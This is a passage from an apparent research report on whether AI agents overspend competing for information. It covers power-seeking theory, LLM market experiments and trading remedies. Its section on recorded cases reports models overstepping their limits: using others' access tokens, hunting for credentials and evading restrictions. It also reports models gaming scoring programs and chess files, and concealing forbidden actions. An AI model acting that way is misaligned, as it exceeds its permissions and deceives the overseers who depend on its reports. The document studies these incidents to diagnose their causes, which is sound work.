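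The proof covers agents that plan perfectly and can always see which state they are in. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the result to many agents that plan less well. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An agent that can always see which state it is in has no use for a data feed, so their theorem gives no reason to expect AI agents to buy one.

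*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for what happens. Under this definition, information can give an agent more power. Without the inspection report, the shopping agent has two plans, to buy the box or to leave it. With the report it has four, because it can also buy only after a good report or only after a bad one. An agent that wants to make money will prefer to buy after a good report, while one that collects broken phones will prefer to buy after a bad one. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose an option that strictly widens its range than one that doesn't. Good's theorem is closely related, since free information can widen the range but never narrow it.

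### The critics and their replies

Information is rarely free, and Gallow argues that an agent therefore won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. If the shopping agent has to pay for the report, it should pay at most $16. An agent that has to deliver a carton of milk quickly should not stop to collect data on the dairy industry, even if the data is free, because collecting it takes time.

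*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that an agent may value other things too. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent that also values its owner's rules could find a password useful and still leave it alone.

A more technical dispute concerns what an agent cares about. In Tarsney's framework, buying the phones after reading a report can lead to the same outcome as buying them without reading it. Gallow treats these as different outcomes, since an agent might care about the reading itself, for example by preferring not to know the future. Gallow proves that if we draw the agent's desires at random and independently for every such outcome, then in any one-off choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be preferred,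 so an action that brings more information no longer has an advantage.

Tarsney answers that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. Gallow also finds a tendency of this sort when agents make a sequence of decisions. Suppose an agent can take one prize now or wait and choose between two others. If its desires are random, its favourite is one of the later prizes two times in three, so it usually waits. But Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources or improve one's own abilities. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow suggested that critics should challenge his method of drawing desires at random, since the rest is standard theory.

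Thorstad has another objection to counting options. If programmers replaced an agent's "off" state with a large network of states in which it only counts sheep, the reasoning of Turner and colleagues would imply that most goals favour going there, because the network contains so many options. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so alike, then the number of options is not a good guide to what the agent will do. Likewise, splitting a useless file into a thousand useless pages gives an agent no more reason to read it.

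Even Tarsney's results don't always determine which option an agent will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied with any outcome but one | succeeds every time | succeeds 5 times in 6 |
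| Agent satisfied with only one outcome | succeeds 1 time in 3 | succeeds 1 time in 2 |

An agent that mainly wants to avoid disaster would pay more for a service that warns of bankrupt suppliers than for one that finds underpriced stock, but an agent looking for a rare bargain would prefer the second. We can't say which service agents in general would want without knowing something about their goals.

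Much of this debate is about whether AI could disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI system might seek power without seeking enough to cause extinction, just as countries seek power without destroying all their competitors. This is an important reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it gives little reason to expect fewer information races, which require only agents that spend $40 on a faster feed. The objection about cost matters much more here, because it implies that how much data an agent seeks depends on its task and the price.

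The owner of a trading or shopping agent knows something about its goal, usually because they chose its reward. We can then ask the narrower question of whether a particular piece of information would help the agent earn that reward.

### A test using a diagram of causes

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to judge whether an agent will seek information without being told to. We draw a diagram with points for the agent's decision, its reward and everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent can see that fact before it decides. To test whether the agent would benefit from seeing a fact, we add an arrow from it to the decision and check whether the agent's best average reward could rise.

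The shape of the diagram is enough to tell whether a rise is possible. We trace every route from the fact to the reward that the agent's decision can affect, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and check whether what the agent already sees blocks the route. There are two ways for a route to be blocked:

- It passes through something the agent already sees, which is either a link in a chain of causes or a common cause of the facts on both sides of it.
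- It passes through a common effect of the facts on both sides of it, and the agent sees neither that effect nor anything the effect influences.

The agent has no reason to look if every route is blocked, but it could have one if any route is open. Everitt and colleagues prove that, at least for a single decision, no test based only on the diagram's shape can do better.

We can apply this to the headphone shop, where an agent sets a customer's price and a private record shows the customer's income. Suppose income affects the shop's profit only by changing the most the customer will pay.

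| What the agent is rewarded for | What it already sees | Could the income record help? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | The cost of the headphones | Yes |
| Profit | The cost and a browsing history that hints at the customer's limit | Yes |
| Profit | The cost and the customer's exact limit | No |
| Applying a published price list correctly | The price list | No |

In the first two rows, an income record helps the agent estimate the customer's limit, and that limit affects profit. In the third, the agent already knows the limit, so the record adds nothing. In the last, the limit has no effect on the reward. An owner who doesn't want an agent to seek income records could therefore change the agent's reward instead of trying to lock up every record.

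When an agent sees a common effect of two things, it can have a reason to look up one of them even if that one is irrelevant by itself. Suppose an agent sets headphone prices for a shop and can see who clicked on a red coupon. Customers click either because they like red or because they are short of money. Favourite colours have no effect on what anyone will pay for headphones. But if Ana clicked and doesn't like red, she is probably short of money, and the agent should offer her a lower price. The shop has therefore given the agent a reason to look up favourite colours by showing it the clicks.

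Banning an agent from looking at a record may not stop the record's contents from affecting the price it charges. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from information that includes their high school. Race influences which school a student attends, so race affects the best predictions even if the predictor isn't given it. Removing the school from the predictor's information ends this effect. Similarly, an agent that can't see a customer's income but can see their postcode may still charge richer people more.

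The test identifies a possible benefit but not its size, which depends on the numbers. It also ignores the resources used in looking, and it assumes that the agent makes the best use of what it sees. A real agent may overlook a useful record or open a useless one by mistake.

### Recorded cases of agents exceeding their access

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model, which reports their tests of it and its known faults. OpenAI's September 2024 card for its o1 model describes a well-known early case of a model seeking access without being told to. In a security exercise, o1 was supposed to break into a practice program and read a hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model searched the network, found a management tool left open by a configuration mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI connected this to instrumental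 convergence, because the model gathered more resources when it couldn't reach its goal by the expected route.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes incidents within the company. In one, a user gave the model a task on GitHub, a website where programmers store code, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it found and used an access token, which works like a password, despite being aware that the token belonged to someone else. The card describes the model as sometimes too ready to take risky actions without asking permission.

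The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports more determined behaviour by earlier versions of that model, which in a few cases searched a computer for credentials, tried to get around restrictions and obtained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own. The card also reports that in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, earlier versions did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it. That figure covers only cases involving concealment, so it doesn't measure how often the model sought extra access.

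Outside testers have recorded much higher rates in tasks where cheating was easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In one attempt, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and submitted it as its own. METR suggested the rates differed so much because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. In February 2025, Palisade Research, another non-profit, told models to win at chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games, for example by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces.

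These percentages don't predict what a shopping agent will do today, because the models are old and the testers chose situations likely to produce the behaviour. Developers' anecdotes come from ordinary work, but they rarely include how often an agent had the same opportunity and didn't take it.

In all these cases, the agent sought something that would help with its current task, rather than collecting passwords or data in case they became useful later. That fits the causal test better than it fits a general drive to acquire. The instructions also contributed, since telling an agent to "win" leaves a lot unspecified. So did human carelessness, because somebody had left a token or a management tool where an agent could find it.

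An owner can separate these causes by giving an agent the same task several times with one thing changed:

| Change to the task | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Make the private file unnecessary for the task | If the agent stops opening it, the goal was the cause |
| Add a clear rule against opening it | If the agent stops, the original instructions were too vague |
| Add a file that the causal test shows to be useless | If the agent opens it as well, it is searching carelessly or collecting for its own sake |

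The owner should repeat each version many times, because an agent may behave differently on each attempt. The most worrying result would be an agent that leaves the file alone when it doesn't need it but opens it when it does, despite a clear rule against doing so. METR found something close to this in o3, which kept cheating in most of its attempts at one task even after being told not to.

### What turns acquisition into a race

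An agent that opens a private file may do serious harm, but it is in a race only if it has rivals who want the same prize. Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, then each has complete power over the toppings. They get in one another's way only if they want different toppings and won't give in. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power will take it from others.

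Suppose the inspection report on the box of phones costs $5. A lone agent buys it and is $11 better off on average. If three agents want the same box, each may buy its own report, though one would be enough.

It also matters whether an agent's gain from information comes from other people. A grower can use a frost forecast to save fruit, while a speculator uses it to profit at other traders' expense. An agent tested alone might buy the forecast just as readily in either case.

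## Testing AI agents in competition with each other

Shimao's two language models made their forecasts separately, and the agents that exceeded their access mostly had no rivals. Other researchers have put language models into small markets to see how they compete. In most of these experiments, the agents get information for free, so the results can show what an agent would gain by knowing more or acting sooner, but not how much it would pay to do so.

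### Shopping agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one. It was instructed to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

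The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and some open-weight models. Depending on the model and the type of business, they took the first proposal to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference.

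This habit gives sellers a reason to race. Suppose a restaurant earns $20 from each order. If buyers choose as GPT-4.1 did, moving from third place to first raises the chance of a sale by 46.7 percentage points, which is worth $9.34 per request. If buyers always take the first proposal, the same move is worth the full $20. Three restaurants competing for the same 10,000 requests a year would then be competing for $200,000, and they could spend most of it on faster computers while serving the same food. If the buyers' agents waited a minute and compared all three proposals, answering in one second instead of two would earn nothing extra.

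Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race in response speed, which they inferred from the buyers' choices rather than observed. The businesses couldn't pay to become faster, and none of the agents learned from earlier sales.

The result is also weaker evidence about quality than about speed. The test of search results used three identical businesses, so if their proposals were also equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Another test, in which the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, gives better evidence of harm. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early proposals. But a longer list also gives an agent more text to keep track of, which could lead to worse choices,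 and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

### What newer models do with a list

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on booking hotel rooms in New York. Each of the 3,600 tasks offered two or three options, based on profiles of 179 real hotels, and every model repeated each task with the options in a different order. Five small models that anyone can download picked whichever option came first 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed the test, though a few still leaned towards one position.

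This does not settle whether newer models still take the first proposal, because the hotel agents saw all their options at once and never had to decide whether to wait for another. That difference matters because, in the simulated market, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose almost evenly among identical businesses in a list but strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive. A platform could test a current model by sending it three proposals ten seconds apart and making the last one $5 cheaper. If the agent still takes the first, its customer pays $5 more than necessary and sellers have a reason to race.

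The hotel bookings also suggest that sellers might compete for another kind of information, namely which model a customer is using. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and a small model called Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 extra for one more point on a ten-point review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay about $500. A hotel that knew which model was shopping could tailor its offer, and Kireyev warns that sellers could adjust prices and rankings this way. Hotels might then spend money on identifying customers' agents, much as the headphone shop bought browsing histories. The experiment included no sellers, so it can't show whether they would.

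### How far prices reveal what agents know

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether agents can learn from one another's trades. Three agents take turns trading a share that pays £1 if a company's profits pass a target and nothing if they don't. Each agent has a private clue, such as whether sales in one country were high, and the three clues together always show whether the share will pay. An automated dealer quotes the prices.

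In the easiest version, the answer is yes if at least two of the three clues are yes. If the first agent's clue is yes, it should push the price to 75p, because there is a 75% chance that at least one other clue is yes too. The second agent can work out the first clue from that price. If its own clue is also yes, it should push the price to £1, and anyone watching then knows the answer without having seen a clue.

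In the hardest version, each agent sees two clues but not the third, and the answer is yes only if exactly two of the three clues are yes. An agent then has to work out what the others would have done if they had seen different clues.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, then 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets that ended within 10p of the true value.

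| Version | Median price of the correct answer, January | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost £1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | almost £1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 73p | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 50p | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better except in the hardest version. In that version, they were confidently wrong in 10.4% of markets, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, but two-thirds of their markets ended near 50p. Observers learn nothing from such a price, although it misleads them less than a wrong one.

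These results imply that the social value of agents' information depends on how well they can interpret one another's trades, as well as on how much they know. Suppose the three agents had each used up £20 of resources to get their clues. In the easy version, a supplier could usually learn the answer from the price, so the £60 would be well spent if the answer saved the supplier £100. In the very hard version, the agents would have spent the same £60, but the price would usually be no more useful to the supplier than a coin toss.

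An agent's profit depended on how capable it was compared with its rivals. Galanis used a public index of AI capability, on which the January models scored from 7 to 46. Each extra point in an agent's score was associated with about £14 more profit for that agent, and each extra point in its market's average score with about £11 less. An agent's own score makes up a third of that average. On these figures, an agent that improves by one point while its rivals stay the same gains about £10.40 and costs each of the two rivals about £3.70. If all three improve by a point, each gains only about £3. This gain comes from the dealer, because the traders together make more when the final price is more accurate.

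We would expect this pattern in an arms race, since most of what one agent gains from a better model comes from its rivals. But the figures compare different models in only twelve teams, and no agent in the experiment bought an upgrade.

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, used a market with no outside money. Three agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds, and the winners of each round shared the pool. Each agent received a reading of a hidden yes-or-no fact. One agent's reading was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. The best-informed agent took nearly the whole pool in at least four of the five runs.

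A small advantage grows quickly in such a market. Suppose the second agent always puts 90% of its money on its reading and 10% against it, and the reading is right in nine rounds out of ten. The ratio of the perfectly informed agent's wealth to the second agent's grows by 11% in each round when the reading is right, and tenfold in the round when it is wrong. After ten such rounds, the ratio is about 26 times what it was at the start.

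All of that money came from the other two agents, because the pool never grew. Each agent would have had good reason to pay nearly everything it owned for the perfect reading, although the reading was worth nothing to the three as a group. Qian gave the readings away, so we don't know what the agents would have paid.

### Agents that leave resources unused

Agents don't always compete too hard. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. The larger server broke down and then recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable.

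In one test, 12 agents still had jobs to do, and the smaller server could complete only two jobs per round. An agent had little to lose by trying the larger server, since most requests to the smaller one would fail. But in 1,152 decisions, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried the larger server unless the instructions explained that it could recover. With that explanation and a more detailed status report, Luna chose the larger server in 58% of its decisions and Haiku in 99%. In Hirshleifer's terms, the agents had been putting too little effort into discovery.

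Ezaki and colleagues then told nine remaining agents that a request to the larger server had just succeeded. The larger server could complete six jobs and the smaller one two, so the agents could have finished eight. With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, which completed six jobs while the smaller one sat idle. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Capacity went unused because the agents crowded onto one server, not because they held back to leave room for others.

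Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, helped two of the models. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 jobs to 7.25, and Gemini's rose from 5.04 to 7.25. Haiku's agents kept choosing the same server as each other.

Agents that share a model and a news feed might crowd into the same research. Nine trading agents could all pay to study one company and ignore another that nobody has examined. Most of the spending on the first company would be duplicated, and the second would get too little research. A regulator who looked only at total spending would miss both problems.

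Accurate information could even slow the group down when neither server had failed. When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 first chose the larger one. The ten it rejected then moved to the smaller server, and the eight rejected there moved back to the larger one. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the group finished sooner.

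### Contests in which agents do spend

Some experiments record what agents spend on computing, but not what they spend on information they have chosen to buy. In the auctions in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting processed 257 million tokens, or fragments of text, in each run and ranked in the middle. The most frequent winner used 65 million, so extra computing didn't guarantee success. But these figures are a poor measure of how much research the agents chose to do, because more than 90% of a typical model's cost came from text fed into it, mainly the growing record of earlier rounds.

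*Cattle Trade* (2026) had agents bid for sets of cards. The best players paid 600 to 750 coins per set, while one weaker model paid 1,193. In one game, a DeepSeek model raised its bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds in which nobody else was bidding. Agents can evidently overspend without competition, so a study of races needs a version with only one agent.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) describes a live tournament in which people entered their own agents. The agents had accounts that started at $50 and staked money on forecasting models. In one round in New York, five agents reversed their models' predictions because the reversed predictions fitted a practice scoreboard better. Those five lost between 10.1% and 34.3%, while the other six gained between 11.9% and 21.8%. Under Good's theorem, free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker, but this doesn't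 apply to an agent that misinterprets the information.

In the same tournament, some agents searched the computer for API keys, which work like passwords for paid services, and one guessed a missing character in a key. Others refused to copy rival participants' models. The record covers 91 agents but contains only eight such incidents, counting the refusals, which is too few to estimate how often agents would spy on rivals.

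Knowing about rivals may also help sellers at their customers' expense. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), two pricing agents with different setups could see each other's prices. They soon settled at high prices, and one profited by staying slightly below the other. The effect varied with the agents' setups, and the agents did not have to pay to see the prices.

None of these experiments, and no other we know of, compares what agents spend on information with the amount that would be best for everyone together. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of language models with human players. None covered Tullock's raffle or contests in which the highest spender always wins. Yao, Zhang and Chen came closer in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026). They tested whether agents bidding for shares of a fixed resource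 would coordinate on the best outcome for the group or play selfishly, but the resource wasn't information.

People don't always overspend on information either. In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), human volunteers stated how much they would pay for information before choosing a school. On average, they offered less than they should have according to theory in all three versions of the experiment. Earlier experiments gave mixed results, and these volunteers had practised a lot beforehand, which may have stopped them from overspending.

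### AI traders in prediction markets

Kalshi and Polymarket run prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections and inflation figures. Galanis cites a 2026 study which found that Kalshi's forecasts of American inflation and economic growth were at least as accurate as professional ones. Traders' spending on information could therefore benefit people who never bet but use the forecasts to make decisions. Galanis also cites a 2024 study which found that a small minority of traders in such markets were well informed, and that markets that included them forecast better. That study identified informed traders by how they traded, which doesn't show whether a person or a program made the decisions.

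Law360's *Prediction Market Regulators, Bad Actors In AI Arms Race* reports that, according to lawyers who work on such cases, investigators are starting to make effective use of the same AI technology that would-be cheats have used to bet. Their opinion is useful as a warning, but the article doesn't measure how many traders use AI or how much they make.

Sheng and colleagues (2026), whom Galanis cites, found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Better-run funds may have adopted it first, so AI might not have caused the whole difference. The result also doesn't show how much of the extra profit came at other investors' expense.

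Sellers of trading bots have a reason to advertise the accounts that made money. To check a seller's profit claims, a regulator would need the results of every account that used the bot, including closed ones, after deducting data and computing costs. Even if the profits are real, they are evidence only of private value, not of value to society.

### An experiment that would measure overspending

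A good experiment would let agents choose how much to spend on information in a market where the researcher already knows the best total. Suppose each agent starts with $100 and competes for another $100 in Tullock's raffle, where each ticket is a $1 database query. Agents keep what they don't spend, and the money they spend on queries leaves the experiment to represent real resources being used up.

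In most versions, the prize comes entirely from other traders, and nobody else can use the news. In one version, the first query also leads to news that saves $60 of fruit, and this $60 is part of the winner's $100.

| Version | Best total spending for society | Predicted total spending |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, news of no use to others | $0 | $1 |
| Two agents, news of no use to others | $0 | $50 |
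| Ten agents, news of no use to others | $0 | $90 |
| Two agents, news saves $60 of fruit | $1 | $50 |
| Two agents, most queries always wins, news of no use to others | $0 | about $100 on average |

The main outcome would be actual spending minus the best total. It has two parts:

actual − best = (predicted − best) + (actual − predicted).

The first part is waste that the rules encourage even among sensible rivals, and the second comes from the agents themselves. If two agents spend $70 in the second version, $50 of the waste comes from the rules and $20 from the agents' training or instructions. If they spend only $30, that is less than the $50 the theory predicts, but society still loses $30.

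Researchers could then look for the causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Tell agents to "beat your rival" instead of "maximise profit after costs" | Whether the instructions cause overspending |
| Stop deducting the cost of queries from the agent's reward | Whether agents ignore bills that their owners pay |
| Sell a list of the rival's past purchases for $5 | Whether agents pay to spy |
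| Offer a second prize that needs a different database | Whether agents using the same model crowd into the same research |
| Replace some agents with people or with programs that follow the formula | Whether the behaviour is peculiar to language models |

A list of the rival's purchases can't save any fruit or make the prize bigger, so everything spent on it is waste. A further version could replace the raffle with the market that Galanis used and have agents buy their clues. A program playing a supplier would choose how much to produce based on the price, so the benefit of a more informative price could be measured in the same units as the spending.

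Researchers should test many models with many wordings of the instructions. Ezaki and colleagues found that agents with the same model and the same prompt often make the same choice, so a thousand runs of one model reveal little about other models. Researchers should also publish their predictions before they begin, as Qian did. Qian's experiment made about 43,000 calls to the model and cost $138.76, so expense is not much of an obstacle.

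It is harder to know whether an agent would spend its owner's money the way it spends play money. A platform could find out by offering the same queries to customers' agents, with the owners' consent and a small budget of real money.

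## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

In the opening example, two trading agents each spend $40 to be early, for an even chance of winning $100. A remedy could change the prize, the cost of competing for it or the rule that picks the winner. The company could remove the prize by asking the exchange to pause trading while it releases the news. A regulator could raise the cost by taxing fast equipment. The exchange could change the rule so that the shares no longer go to whichever order arrives first.

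| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | Rule | A large stock exchange used them until 2020 |
| Delays for incoming orders | Rule | In use on an American exchange |
| Taxes on speed | Cost | Proposed |
| Priority auctions | Rule | In use on a blockchain since 2025 |
| Publishing to everyone at once | Prize | Tested on one economic survey |
| Pooling data | Prize and cost | In use for web pages, effect on races unmeasured |
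| Charging for access | Cost | In use, with weak evidence from one blockchain |
| Buyers' agents that wait and compare | Rule | Proposed |
| Rewards that don't pay for beating rivals | Prize | Proposed |
| Narrow permissions and spending caps | Cost | In use for security, untested against races |
| Mediators | Rule | Proposed |

### Batch auctions

A batch auction collects orders over a short interval and executes them together at one price. Suppose a sniper's messages reach the exchange 5 microseconds before a dealer's, and a price jump makes the dealer's old quote worth $80 to whoever takes it. If the exchange handles messages one at a time, the sniper always wins the $80.

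With an auction every 100 milliseconds, both messages usually arrive in the same interval, and the dealer's cancellation takes effect before anybody trades. The sniper gains only if the interval ends in the 5 microseconds between the two messages. If jumps are equally likely at any moment, the chance is 5 in 100,000, so the lead is worth 0.4 cents per jump.

| Sniper's lead | One message at a time | Auction every 100 milliseconds | Auction every 5 seconds |
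|---|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | $80 | 0.4 cents | 0.008 cents |
| 50 milliseconds | $80 | $40 | 80 cents |

Even the 0.4 cents depends on only one sniper beating the dealer. If two do, they have to outbid each other for the same shares, which pushes the price towards the new value and gives the dealer most of the gain. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, 2023) describes this as replacing competition on speed with competition on price.

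The interval between auctions has to be long compared with the leads that people can buy. An auction every 100 milliseconds would only halve the value of the 50-millisecond lead that Truth API reportedly sells. If one shopping agent reacts three seconds faster than another, a platform would need intervals of about five minutes to cut the value of that lead to 1% of its original level.

Longer intervals make everyone wait, and traders don't know until the interval ends whether they have bought anything. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) cites two earlier estimates of the best interval for shares, both around half a second.

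They also show how batch auctions can fail when some traders have private information. Suppose a dealer offers two shares for sale, and either one or two buyers will turn up, with equal probability. Because buyers may know something, a share is worth $11 if one turns up and $12 if both do. The dealer can ask $11.50 for the first share and make 50 cents whenever there is only one buyer, even though we might expect competition to force the dealer to offer the shares at $11 and $12, for no profit.

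A rival can't profitably undercut the dealer's $11.50 offer by offering a share at $11.40. With one buyer, the rival gains 40 cents. With two, both shares sell at the auction's single price of $11.50 but are worth $12 each, so the rival loses 50 cents. On average, the rival loses money.

When trading is busy and informed traders are common, such markups can cost investors more than sniping does. Eibelshäuser and Smetak propose letting dealers make their offers depend on how many more buyers than sellers turn up. An exchange could spot the problem by checking how much dealers still earn on a trade after the price has had time to adjust.

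### Taiwan's move away from auctions

The Taiwan Stock Exchange ran an auction about every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. We can look for the benefits of batch auctions by checking what happened when they ended.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest companies with similar companies in South Korea. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the months between, when the pandemic was disrupting markets. They split the cost of trading into adverse selection and the part dealers kept after prices had moved.

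| Measure | Change relative to South Korea |
|---|---|
| Adverse selection | +36.4% |
| What dealers kept | −10.9% |
| Total cost of trading (effective spread) | +5.1% |
| Shares traded | +5.8% |

Adverse selection rose, as the theory of sniping predicts. Dealers kept less, which fits the markups that Eibelshäuser and Smetak describe, though dealers' costs may also have fallen because they could now adjust their holdings at any moment. For the least-traded third of the companies, the two changes cancelled out. Prices didn't clearly become more informative, since only one of four measures improved.

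The rise in total cost is less certain than the rise in adverse selection. Indriawan and colleagues estimated each row separately, and the first two percentage changes roughly cancel out when applied to the average costs before the switch. A version of the paper from eight months earlier measured price changes over 30 seconds instead of 15 and matched the companies differently. In that version, adverse selection rose by 24%, or by 8% after allowing for changes in trading volume and volatility, and what dealers kept went up instead of down.

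Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about costs. It estimates that the switch saved investors between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year, and reports that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled. Citadel Securities trades as a dealer in continuous markets, so it has an interest in the answer.

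Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures cost. Citadel Securities uses how far prices moved within two minutes as a stand-in for the spread. But prices also move because of news, and a dealer can charge a wide spread around a price that hardly moves. Citadel Securities also estimates the saving by comparing Taiwan with itself a year earlier. It uses Hong Kong as a comparison for volume and volatility, but not for the saving.

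The two studies also count shares on offer differently. Citadel Securities adds up the shares at the five best prices on each side of the market, while Indriawan and colleagues count only those at the best price and find a small fall. Both could be right, because a pension fund selling a large holding might have found more buyers after the switch, while someone selling a few shares paid a slightly wider spread.

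Both studies found that trading volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, but Indriawan and colleagues suspect that sniping produced much of the extra trading. Exchanges earn fees on every trade, so they may prefer continuous trading even if investors don't.

The exchange also introduced new order types on the day of the switch, according to The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), and neither study can separate their effect from that of continuous trading. Five seconds is also a long interval. Taiwan had already shortened it from 25 seconds between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that this improved the market overall.

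Taiwan therefore provides fairly good evidence that batch auctions reduce sniping, but weak evidence that they make trading cheaper. Neither study measured what firms spent on speed, so we don't know how much waste the auctions prevented.

### Delays and taxes on speed

If an exchange delays every message equally, a firm that was 5 microseconds ahead stays 5 microseconds ahead. A delay helps only if it doesn't apply to the dealer's corrections to its quotes. For example, if orders to buy wait one millisecond but cancellations take effect at once, a dealer who reacts less than a millisecond after the snipers always cancels before their orders execute.

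The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, while its own computer adjusts some posted orders without the delay. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) describes the main purpose of this arrangement as protecting posted orders when prices are moving quickly.

Dealers can use the delay to back out of honest trades. A dealer might offer 1,000 shares on each of two exchanges, see a pension fund buy on one, and cancel on the other before the fund's second order gets through. The fund would notice that it often received fewer shares than the screen had shown when it placed its order. If each message gets its own random delay, a firm can also send a hundred copies and hope that one gets through quickly.

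A tax instead raises the cost of being early. In the opening example, being early raises an agent's chance of winning $100 by 50 percentage points, whatever the other agent does. That is worth $50, so each agent pays the $40 price. A tax of $11 would raise the price to $51, and neither agent would buy. The tax would raise no money, but it would save the $80 of resources that the two agents now use up.

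When rivals can choose how much to spend, a tax reduces the waste without ending the race. In Tullock's raffle, two rivals competing for $100 spend $50 between them, whatever a unit of effort costs. If a tax doubles the price of effort, they still spend $50, but $25 goes to the government and only $25 pays for real resources.

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (2015), by Biais, Foucault and Moinas, recommends such a tax. In their model, fast connections help institutions search many exchanges for a good price, but also expose slower traders to adverse selection. Buyers of speed ignore that harm, so they buy too much speed. The best policy in the model is to tax speed according to the harm it does, while letting fast and slow traders use the same market. This tax falls on the equipment, unlike the flat tax on trades that Pavan and colleagues reject.

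A tax on speed is hard to put into practice because somebody has to estimate the harm and decide what counts as speed. If the law taxes microwave links, a firm may hire better programmers instead. Purchases of the links would then fall while the races stayed as close and as frequent as before.

### Selling the right to go first

A priority auction sells the right to go first instead of giving it to whoever arrives first. The rollup Arbitrum has held one every minute since 17 April 2025, under the name Timeboost:

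1. Traders submit secret bids for the next 60-second round. Bidding closes 15 seconds before the round starts.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.
3. During the round, the network handles the winner's transactions as soon as they arrive and holds everyone else's back for 200 milliseconds.

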